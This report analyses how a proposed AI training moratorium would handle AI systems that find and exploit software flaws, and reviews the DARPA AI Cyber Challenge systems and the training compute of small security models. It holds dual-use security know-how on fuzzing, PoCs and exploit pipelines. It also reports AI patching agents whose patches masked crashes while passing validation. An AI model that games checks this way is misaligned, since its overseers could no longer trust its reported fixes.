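# Specialized AI for vulnerability discovery and exploit generation under a training moratorium

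## What a training moratorium would ban and exempt

A training moratorium is an agreed halt to AI training above a set limit, usually on the amount of computation. No moratorium is in force, but researchers and campaign groups have drafted several, mainly because they fear that companies will build AI systems nobody can control. The drafters generally want to stop the largest training runs and keep narrow, useful systems such as self-driving cars. AI systems that find security flaws in software and write code to exploit them are hard to classify under such a scheme, because software makers use them to repair products before an attack and intruders can use much the same systems to break in. Governments that halt large AI training would have to decide whether developers may keep training these systems.

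The most detailed draft of a moratorium comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They offer the text as an illustration, call its numbers best guesses and concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

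### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft defines the size of a training run as the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. States would ban every run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the computation used to train near-frontier models of 2025. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and provide all the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would be present at the training facility, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on a whitelist, and the coalition's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

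Post-training has a separate, lower limit, and states would ban runs above 10^23 FLOP. The term covers further training of an existing model, for example to specialize it, and Scher and colleagues extend it to all training of models that predate the agreement. A developer would also need approval for post-training between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, because the draft's definitions count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training runs.

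Existing models would stay in use, however much computation went into training them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, and no government could recall the copies. Attackers and defenders would therefore both keep access to whatever skill at finding and exploiting software flaws the open-weight models have when the moratorium begins.

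MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the drafters would have preferred to limit capability itself. But developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then containment may be impossible. A developer can estimate total FLOP before a run starts, and inspectors can check the estimate against chip use. Total FLOP also rises with cost and, roughly, with capability, though better data and algorithms can make the smaller of two runs produce the stronger model. Researchers understand much less well how computation improves capability when developers use it for post-training or for running the finished model. Both uncertainties matter for security tools, whose makers often start from an existing model and let it work for a long time on one program. Total FLOP also doesn't reflect purpose, so 10^23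 FLOP used on medical scans counts the same as 10^23 used on exploit code.

States would enforce the limits by tracking hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-center chips) would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspection, within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The newest version of the draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 GB per cluster, to stop people from spreading a forbidden run over many small clusters.

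Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit precision, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, reaching the post-training ceiling of 10^23 would take 73 days. A cluster of the permitted size is therefore adequate for specializing an old model but poorly suited to training a large one from scratch. Training beyond about the first week would be illegal without approval, but MIRI concedes that authorities probably cannot monitor clusters of this size reliably.

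The thresholds would also become less effective if AI research continued unchecked. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match one of about 9 × 10^24 today. In December 2025, MIRI raised the possibility that catch-up progress, which lets later developers match an existing model with less computation, is 60-fold a year.

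Article VIII of the draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular applications stays legal if it does not advance general cognitive ability. The article lists fields to encourage, including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modeling. The list does not name security research, but it ends with "other specialized applications". It is debatable whether bug-finding qualifies, because a model that finds subtle flaws has to understand code, and a method that improves its reasoning about code may well make it better at programming in general, including programming AI systems.

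### The exemption clause

An exemption, which the drafters call a "carveout", is permission to train or use a class of systems that the moratorium would otherwise ban or monitor. Under the fourth paragraph of Article IV, a developer could be allowed to exceed 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's oversight, or runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could be presumed approved. The paragraph lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe by the ...", who heads the technical body. The list does not name cybersecurity, and neither did the earlier draft, but the last category could cover it.

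The rule on who grants exemptions has changed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, provided for an Executive Council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Under Article IV, any exemption needed a two-thirds majority, or ten of the fifteen votes. In the newest version, the technical body grants exemptions without a vote, but the United States and China, the initial members of a much smaller council, can each veto them. This could make exemptions harder to get for systems that write exploits, because two governments that regularly accuse each other of hacking would each have to tolerate such training by the other.

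The exemption's wording also has a gap that matters more for security tools than for cars. The exemption is defined by the 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP thresholds and doesn't mention the separate limit on post-training. Read literally, it would let a developer train a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP but not use the same amount to post-train an existing one. A company that wants to specialize a model it already has would need permission for post-training.

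Scher and colleagues give no reason for leaving cybersecurity off the list, but they discuss it in the 2026 conference version of the paper, in response to the objection that the world could simply build defensive technology and adapt. They reply that defenders may eventually harden all critical infrastructure, but that there will probably be a period in which AI systems can attack before other AI systems have finished the hardening. They use this as an argument for stopping large training runs. It can also support an exemption, because if the moratorium began during such a period, the models capable of attack would remain in use and defenders would want better tools than the ones they had.

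The drafters also seem to expect governments to keep some offensive tools. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* sketches a first stage in which the United States and China promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The final agreement would let states carry out narrow cyber operations against facilities developing superintelligence, either in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. These rules restrict which targets states may attack but don't limit the training of the tools.

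*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals, with compute thresholds ranging from 10^21 FLOP in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10^25 FLOP in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. Some also set a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, including those specialized for cyber tasks.

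The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend covers advanced general-purpose AI. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and governance, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. On a strict reading of that scope, a narrow bug-finding system falls outside the treaty and needs no exemption. MIRI's draft treats the same system like any other AI, so its developer would have to stay below a threshold or qualify under the exemption clause.

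The audit approach could be harsher on general models with strong exploit skills. Evaluators usually test for cyber-offense as a dangerous capability, so such a model might draw more scrutiny than it would for its size alone. Scholefield and colleagues caution that these tests are immature. Changing the prompt can shift a model's score significantly, and a model that passes a test for a dangerous skill may still be of little help to a real attacker.

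### One bug, from flaw to patch

Much of the argument over an exemption concerns the steps between discovering a flaw and removing it. Suppose a server lets its clients check that the connection is still open. The client sends a short word and a number giving its length, and the server sends the word back. The programmer forgot to make the server check that the number matches the word's actual length. A client that sends "hello" and gives the length as 5,000 gets back the word plus the next 4,995 characters in the server's memory, possibly including other people's passwords. The missing check is a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something unauthorized.

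A tester might find this bug by fuzzing, which means running the program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Eventually the fuzzer produces a message with the wrong length, and a memory-checking tool halts the server at the illegal read. The tester saves that message as a proof of concept (PoC), an input or procedure that shows the vulnerability is real. At this point it only stops a test server. An exploit is code that uses the vulnerability to do something unauthorized. Here it would be a script that sends the message thousands of times to somebody else's server, collects the leaked memory and searches it for passwords. Writing the exploit takes little extra work for this bug, but for many others it takes much more work than finding the flaw.

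The patch, a code change that removes the vulnerability, adds one check that discards any message whose stated length exceeds its real length. The flaw is a zero-day until a fix is available and becomes an N-day once the fix is public. An N-day remains dangerous on every server whose owner has not installed the new version, and attackers can read the patch to learn where the flaw was.

### Four kinds of "cyber AI"

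People use the phrase "cyber AI" for at least four different things, and MIRI's draft would treat them very differently.

A plain fuzzer contains no trained model. It typically mutates its inputs, records which parts of the program each input reaches, and keeps the inputs that reach new parts. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters, and a fuzzer of this sort has no model parameters to optimize. Classifying it as AI would therefore make little practical difference, though a lawyer could perhaps argue for doing so, because the draft's broad definition of AI includes systems that act in "cyber domains" under unpredictable conditions. Scher and colleagues admit that the definition may be too wide.

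A developer can also train a small model for a single security task, such as flagging functions in source code that look vulnerable. Because this involves a training run, the rules depend on how much compute it uses. The developer needs no permission for a run below 10^22 FLOP, but a larger run is subject to inspection and the whitelist. Whether useful models of this type can be trained below that threshold has to be measured, but any that can be will not need an exemption.

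Many current tools involve no new training either, because they are scaffolds around a general model. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of steps. A security team might write one that gives the model a program's source code, lets it run a debugger, and has it test suspected vulnerabilities before reporting them. A cyber reasoning system, which finds and fixes vulnerabilities without human help, combines AI models with fuzzers and program analysis in a similar way. The FLOP thresholds do not apply to this work, and the drafters do not require whitelisting for methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The research rules are less clear. In their commentary on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues include advances in inference algorithms, meaning better ways of running a finished model, in the research that states would have to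 prohibit. That might cover a scaffold that made models more capable at every kind of task, but presumably not one that only made them better at using a debugger.

The remaining case is a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its day, that a developer specializes by post-training. The developer might reward the model each time one of its exploits works or one of its patches holds. If the model predates the moratorium, the developer could do this freely up to 10^22 FLOP and with approval up to 10^23. Building a new and larger model as the starting point would require an exemption from the 10^24 limit. The model's skill at security rests largely on its general abilities in programming and reasoning, and it keeps most of those after specialization. A developer with a cybersecurity exemption could therefore also build a stronger general model, which Scher and colleagues wrote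 their draft to prevent.

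## How the AI Cyber Challenge systems find and fix bugs

The best-documented cyber reasoning systems come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its counterpart for health, ARPA-H, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached the final, and the rules required them to publish their code. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines all seven codebases and the organizers' records of the final. Zhang and Park's group includes organizers and members of three finalist teams, so it had excellent access but is not entirely independent. All seven systems combine fuzzers with language models, though in different ways.

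### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A tester who wants to fuzz a program first needs a harness, a short piece of code that passes an input to the part of the program under test. For the server with the missing length check, the harness would give each generated message directly to the function that answers connection checks, with no network in between. The tester then compiles the program with extra instructions that record which branches of the code run, and with a sanitizer, which checks operations such as memory accesses for errors. After that the fuzzer repeats a simple loop:

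1. Start with a collection of seed inputs, such as ordinary valid messages, and record the branches that each one reaches.
2. Pick an input from the collection and mutate it, for instance by flipping bits, deleting a few bytes or joining it to part of another input.
3. Run the harness on the mutated input.
4. If the sanitizer reports an error, or the program crashes or runs out of time or memory, save the input as a possible PoC.
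5. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection. Then return to step 2.

Keeping the inputs that reach new branches makes the search practical. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with a particular four-byte code. If the program compares all four bytes at once, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. If it compares them one at a time, each correct byte reaches a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps the partial match. A fuzzer that mutates the right byte each time then needs about 4 × 256, or 1,024, guesses on average.

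Without a sanitizer, many memory errors would go unnoticed. The processor stops a program only when it touches a page of memory it isn't allowed to access, and a read that runs a few bytes past the end of a message usually stays within a permitted page. AddressSanitizer, the most common sanitizer for C, surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and stops the program when it touches one. Other kinds of errors need different sanitizers. For example, one bug planted in the contest, an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, required a sanitizer for undefined behavior, and Zhang and colleagues found that only one team handled it correctly.

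Google's OSS-Fuzz service maintains harnesses and build scripts for more than 1,000 open-source projects. The contest drew its targets from these projects, so for almost all tasks the teams did not have to write harnesses.

### What symbolic execution and language models add

Symbolic execution helps with conditions that a fuzzer is unlikely to satisfy by chance. The tool treats the input as a set of unknowns and collects the conditions they must meet for the program to follow a given path. A solver then looks for values that fit. If a branch runs only when 3x + 5 equals 3,005, the solver returns x = 1,000. The method becomes slow in large programs, because 30 independent yes-or-no branches allow about a billion paths. Concolic execution, a common compromise, runs the program on an actual input, records the conditions along that path, and solves for an input that would take a different turn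 at one of the branches.

Team Atlanta, which won the competition, was the only finalist to build concolic execution into its system. Its members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. The team reported in its account of the final that even state-of-the-art tools needed substantial engineering before they could handle software of realistic size.

Language models are most useful when the obstacle is the meaning or format of the input. Six teams had models read the harness and the surrounding code and produce seed inputs for the fuzzers. In every case the model wrote a Python script to generate the inputs, presumably because a script can calculate a length field or checksum that a model would often get wrong. Five teams also had models write PoCs directly, using tools such as debuggers and coverage reports. These teams passed failed attempts to the fuzzers,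 hoping that a few mutations would be enough to cause a crash.

To estimate how much these additions helped, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted bugs and compared its results with the teams'. The contest systems found 22 bugs that the fuzzer missed. For 15 of them, the system had been given a recent code change to examine, which indicated roughly where to look. Some of the 22 could be reached only with inputs that random mutation almost never produces, such as text that matches a regular expression or data in valid zlib compression. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage largely to language models, partly because three teams whose systems consisted mostly of basic fuzzers and models all found bugs of this type. They did not rerun the systems without the models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

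All the systems missed the same two bugs in the file-transfer tool curl because the bugs required several exact transformations in a row, in one case AES encryption with Base64 encoding, and the models' small errors accumulated from step to step.

### The contest and its 2016 predecessor

DARPA had already run a contest for autonomous systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. The competing systems worked on compiled programs that the organizers had written for a simplified operating system with seven system calls. Each system had to find flaws, exploit them in rival teams' programs and patch them in its own.

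The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software in C and Java, and the systems did not attack each other. A PoC only had to make a test harness fail, so the results give little evidence about the harder work of writing exploits. There was still some rivalry, because the organizers tested every patch against all teams' PoCs. Trail of Bits, itself a finalist, compared the finalists' strategies in *AIxCC finals* before the results came out, and disclosed that it chose some PoCs to try to break other teams' patches.

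Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven. The final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025 without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems received 53 tasks, but five had no harness and didn't count toward the score. The other 48 contained 63 planted bugs, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organizers drew on old vulnerabilities but wrote most of the bugs by hand so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. The systems had 12 hours for tasks that covered a whole codebase and six for tasks that covered a recent change.

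The scoring favored repair. Teams earned 3 to 6 points for a patch and 1 to 2 for a PoC, with the value falling by half between an immediate submission and the deadline. They earned at most 1 point for a correct verdict on a warning from a static analyzer (a tool that checks code without running it). Teams could also bundle submissions about the same bug, gaining up to 7 points if the links were right and losing up to 7 if they were wrong.

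The organizers then multiplied the score for each task by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. Teams lost few points unless many of their submissions were wrong. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, while one with 50% lost about 6% of its points and one with 40% lost 13%.

### From candidate to validated patch

Suppose an update to the server removes its length check, and the organizers ask a system to examine the update. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, Atlantis, in detail. Atlantis would handle the bug roughly as follows.

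A language model reads the update and flags the line that copies characters into the reply, because nothing limits how many it copies. The bug is only a candidate at this stage, and most systems had to filter out many false candidates. Theori, which finished third, measured confidence by the probability its model assigned to its own verdict, which took little compute.

Next the system looks for a PoC. One agent (a model that works through a task with tools) finds an input that makes the program reach the copying line, and another changes the input so that the stated length exceeds the real one. Meanwhile, fuzzers test the same harness. When a sanitizer stops the server, Atlantis runs the message again in a copy of the organizers' environment. It also checks that the version before the update doesn't crash on the same message, which confirms that the update introduced the bug. It then compares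 the stack trace, the list of function calls under way at the crash, with those of earlier crashes and discards duplicates. In the final, Atlantis generated 1,003 PoCs, of which 118 passed verification.

The stack trace points to the line where the server failed, but the root cause is the missing check, which may be in another file. Four teams built a separate component to find the cause before writing a patch, and three of them compared several PoCs for the same bug.

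A model then writes the patch from the crash report, the relevant code and any earlier failed attempts. Atlantis had eight patching agents of different designs and stopped when one produced a valid patch. To validate a patch, the system rebuilds the program, reruns the PoC and runs the project's own tests. If a check fails, the system sends the error message back to the model for another attempt. Rebuilding a large program can take ten minutes or more, so Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, built a platform that keeps a snapshot of the compiled program and recompiles only what the patch has changed.

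### Patches with and without a PoC

Most patching pipelines need a PoC because nothing else directly tests whether the bug is gone. A patch that does nothing would still compile and pass the project's tests, which check that ordinary functions still work. The crash also helps the patching model locate the bug. Patching worked much less well for bugs that leave little trace, and no team patched any of four infinite loops in Java projects. A defensive system of this type therefore has to be able to trigger the bugs it repairs, and removing that ability would make its patches less reliable.

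Even with a PoC, a bad patch can pass validation. In Team Atlanta's example, a patch wraps a Java program's entry point in code that catches every error, which suppresses the crash but leaves the flaw in place. Zhang and colleagues measured the problem by giving working PoCs to two patching agents, Anthropic's general coding tool Claude Code and a simple agent taken from Atlantis. Two experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent. Some patches added an arbitrary limit to an infinite loop without fixing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colors at the edges.

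The two highest-ranked teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their submitted patches were wrong. Teams with accurate patches generally tested them against several PoCs or asked a model to review them. One of these teams, Shellphish, a university team, fuzzed the patched program for five minutes.

Three teams also tried to patch bugs for which they had no PoC, since some flaws are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. They limited the number of these patches and submitted them late:

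- Theori waited at least 45 minutes, in case a PoC turned up, and made further submissions depend on how well its PoC-based patches had done. According to Trail of Bits, it allowed up to two speculative patches for each confirmed one.
- All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, a small team based at Texas A&M University, waited until half the time had passed. It had a model review each patch and fuzzed the patched program for 25 seconds.
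- Lacrosse, a team from industry, held its patches until 30 minutes before the deadline.

Waiting reduced the points for a correct patch but gave the system more time to find a PoC. Team Atlanta's system could also write patches without a PoC, but the team turned this function off to protect its accuracy. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches written without a PoC.

The three teams that speculated had the lowest patch accuracy in the final, between 23% and 33%, but speculation may not be the main reason. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors by Theori and Fuzzing Brain to bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. These bursts probably occurred because the systems generated many patches in parallel and removed too few duplicates.

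### The results of August 2025

DARPA announced that the seven systems together had found 54 of the planted bugs and patched 43. Published percentages differ because the organizers later changed the total number of planted bugs. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides from the award ceremony, program manager Andrew Carney counted 70, which gives 77% found and 61% patched. The organizers then determined that the final had contained only 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now uses the new total, but the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) still used the old one in September. The corrected announcement also describes 68% as the share of *identified* bugs that the teams patched, but that share is 80% (43 of 54).

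In the semifinal, the teams found 37% of the planted bugs and patched 25%. Changes to the contest may explain part of the later improvement. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if it had its own PoC, which disadvantaged systems that were better at patching than at finding bugs.

The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. Every team found at least one. Most appear less serious than the word "zero-day" suggests. Many only exhaust the program's memory or its call stack, and only two are buffer overflows, which can let an attacker take control of a program.

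The average cost of about $152 per successful task is lower than the cost per distinct bug, because Carney's slides count any successful PoC, patch, verdict on a warning or bundle as a success. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at that average implies about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of distinct bugs. The count presumably includes duplicates, since Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 PoCs for a single planted bug.

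By Kim and colleagues' figures, Team Atlanta spent $103,300 and found 43 bugs, or about $2,400 per bug, while Theori spent $31,800 and found 34, or about $935 per bug. Both totals include patching but not the two years of development.

### How much reliability mattered

The later analysis suggests that much of the contest was easier than the headline results imply. Zhang and colleagues ran a plain fuzzer on 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours, and over three runs it found 34 of the 63 planted bugs. It found 30 of the 40 bugs in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often need a strict format such as XML. The organizers had made many of the C bugs easy to find because they wanted to test patching, so the result doesn't show what fuzzing can do in general.

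The two patching agents together fixed 36 of the 63 bugs when given a PoC. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only these standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had applied them reliably throughout the final.

Few systems managed that. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, almost as many as Trail of Bits (219.4) and Theori (210.7) combined. Both teams were competitive at first but nearly stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the contest's seven phases. The likely cause was a task based on the network analyzer Wireshark, which takes up about 1 TB of disk space when compiled with all its harnesses. Lacrosse's main server ran out of memory and never recovered, and the team finished with 9.6 points. The university team 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many bugs as Team Atlanta but lost most of its patch points because of an error in its submission code.

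The winning system, Atlantis, came close to a similar failure. It skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path, on the assumption that the file belonged to a test harness. Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta noticed that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names, which would have made Atlantis skip those projects' files.

Accuracy also affected the ranking. Theori would have finished second without its 16.3-point penalty. Better engineering could have prevented most of these losses without further training, so developers could still improve such systems considerably under a moratorium.

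### After the contest

All seven teams released their code, which anyone can download, including attackers, but for months few outsiders could use it. Chin and colleagues found that every system had been built around the contest's cloud environment, which the organizers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage. Four teams released a version or a guide for running their systems locally. Chin and colleagues adapted Atlantis to their own platform, which runs without cloud infrastructure, and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them high-severity.

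DARPA also set aside $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, for finalists who used their systems on important real software. When this bug hunt ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000. This count is more informative than the contest's results because none of the bugs were planted, but Cybersecurity Dive does not report how much the teams spent or how much of the code they searched.

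Some teams have since turned their systems into services. Theori sells a system called Xint, which has found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the Postgres database and Apple's kernel for Macs and iPhones. Trail of Bits works with the US health department on medical devices. The devices' software is usually available only in compiled form, which is harder for language models to read than source code, so the company had to build a new system.

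Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the technology. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some operators did not understand how the tools would fit their equipment, and others could not get permission to use them.

### General models and one specialized model

The teams did almost no model training to build these systems, which is the most important fact about them for a moratorium. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and nearly all the rest went to Google and xAI. Each team's three most-used models, listed in Carney's slides, are all general-purpose commercial models, such as GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The teams built scaffolds around those models, so limits on training compute would not have stopped them from building the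 systems.

Success did not always depend on using the most capable model. Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models and divided the work into small, well-defined steps. Team Atlanta found that the small GPT-4o-mini often beat larger models on the team's tasks. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and spent only $1,100 on language models, yet it found 41 bugs, the second most after Team Atlanta's 43.

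These results come from 2025 models, and a halt to training would also stop improvement in the models these systems depend on. Zhang and colleagues point to striking progress in early 2026, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and expect stronger models to allow simpler and more autonomous systems. They think conventional tools are still needed because models continue to report bugs that don't exist and give different answers on different runs.

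Two teams fine-tuned open-weight models, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final, and that model did not write patches. The team had noticed that a patching agent often failed because it lacked the right part of the code. In one test on the web server nginx, 5 of 20 attempts compiled when the agent did not have the definitions of two data structures, compared with 18 of 20 when it did.

Kim and colleagues therefore post-trained one of Meta's open-weight Llama models to choose which definitions to fetch. It requests them over several turns, and a general commercial model then writes the patch. During training, the Llama model received one reward for well-formed requests and another if the final patch compiled, removed the vulnerability and kept the program working. Most teams saw little reason to try anything similar, because suitable training data was hard to get and prompting a commercial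 model gave more predictable results.

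## How much training a specialized cyber model needs

The AI Cyber Challenge teams built their systems with almost no training, but some companies want their own security model because it costs less to run and keeps private source code in-house. Several groups have trained such models. Whether these groups would have needed an exemption depends on how much computation the training took. Outsiders can estimate that from the model's size and the amount of training data.

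### Estimating the size of a run

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard estimate of the computation in a training run is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running a model on one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Some large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count.

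The formula applies directly to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model has to generate its own attempts before the developer can reward the good ones. Generation adds 2 FLOP per parameter, so *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a factor of 8 instead of 6. Many developers also run a frozen copy of the model on every attempt, to keep the trained model from drifting too far from its starting point. This raises the factor to 10 in both *sGPO* (2026) and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). A security agent also has to read the output of its tools, which adds tokens beyond those it generates.

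Suppose a company trains an existing 3-billion-parameter model on a further 10 billion tokens of security text. This takes 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/55 of the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft's reporting duty begins. At the draft's rate for 16 H100s (10^24 FLOP in two years), the training would take about three hours, or a little over five if the company used reinforcement learning with a frozen copy of the model throughout.

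A frontier developer would work on a larger scale, as OpenAI presumably did for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Post-training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which the draft would require the developer to report but does not ban. Using reinforcement learning with a frozen copy of the model for all those tokens would raise the total to 10^23, the ceiling for post-training. Sixteen H100s would need 44 days for the lower figure and would probably run out of memory, because ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 TB for 100 billion parameters, and the chips have 1.28 TB in total. A developer who wanted to hide such a run on a cluster this small would need memory-saving methods.

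Most other proposals would permit both runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits on training. The three besides MIRI's ban only runs above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP and set no numerical limit on post-training. Even the 10^21 FLOP threshold in Scholefield and colleagues' review would permit the run on the 3-billion-parameter model.

### Small models that find vulnerable code

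Cisco's Antares models show what a small training run can achieve on one narrow task. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes three models, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, that locate vulnerable files. Each model receives a general description of a type of weakness, such as command injection, and read-only access to a project's source code. It can use up to 15 commands to search the code and read files, and must then list the files likely to contain the weakness. The models do not write exploits or patches.

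The group started from small general models in IBM's open-weight Granite family and post-trained them in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of 72% security reasoning and 15% examples of searching through code, with general research tasks making up the rest. A much larger open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, generated the reasoning. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each model made several attempts to find a known vulnerability. Software scored the attempts, partly by comparing the files each one named with the correct files, and training reinforced the attempts that scored better than the model's others.

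Vijay and colleagues do not report the number of tokens, training steps or hours, so we can only put bounds on the FLOP they used. They trained on a single machine with eight H100s, which would have to run continuously for 15 days at the draft's rate to reach 10^22 FLOP. To reach that total through reinforcement learning, the largest model would have had to process more than 300 billion tokens, or about 20 million attempts of the maximum length. The run was very probably below the reporting threshold.

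On Cisco's own benchmark of 500 tasks, the Granite models scored almost zero before this training. Afterwards, the 3-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of 0.223. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged files that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable files that the model flags). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.221 at its default setting and 0.229 at its highest reasoning setting, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, scored 0.186. Antares completed all 500 tasks in 15 minutes for less than $1, while GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141.

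An F1 of 0.223 is still low. On average, 30% of the files that Antares named were vulnerable, and it found 22% of the vulnerable files. Its F1 was 0.83 on projects smaller than 100 KB, but only 20 tasks were that small. On the 223 tasks with more than 10 MB of code, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Antares.

The comparison probably favors Antares, because Cisco trained it on the same 15-command procedure that the benchmark uses, whereas GPT-5.5 had to adapt to it. GPT-5 scored half as high as the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which suggests that the benchmark partly measures how well a model handles the procedure. Every task contained a vulnerability, so the scores don't measure how often Antares flags sound code as vulnerable. In *wardensight-1b*, emiluzelac, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tested the 1-billion-parameter version on 500 WordPress plugins whose makers had already fixed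 the flaw, and it recognized three of them as clean.

Despite these weaknesses, Vijay and colleagues call Antares a "dual-use artifact" because it can locate exploitable flaws in anyone's code. Cisco released the two smaller models under terms that forbid offensive use and withheld the largest. According to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026), the company also vets people who want to download the models and worked with US government agencies on the release. The models offer little resistance to misuse because Cisco did not train them to refuse harmful requests, according to fdtn-ai's *antares-350m*, the model card for the smallest version. Caution may not be the only reason Cisco withheld the largest model, which it plans to build into its own security products and described as "coming soon" in the launch announcement. A FLOP threshold would not have required any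 of these precautions.

An earlier model, VulnLLM-R, allows a better estimate of training compute. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to judge whether a function is vulnerable and what type of flaw it has. They trained it on reasoning generated by two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, keeping only reasoning that led to the right answer. The training set had about 13,000 samples of at most 32,000 tokens each, so one pass through it took at most 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. The paper does not give the number of passes, but training would have needed more than 500 to reach 10^22 FLOP.

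The larger models probably used more computation to write the reasoning than the small model used to learn from it. Each larger model tried every sample eight times. Eight attempts by QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, take about 12 times as much computation as training the small model once on an answer of the same length. MIRI concedes that the rules for counting FLOP need more work, and a treaty would have to specify whether computation used to generate training data counts toward the limit. Even if it counted, the total here would probably be well below 10^22 FLOP.

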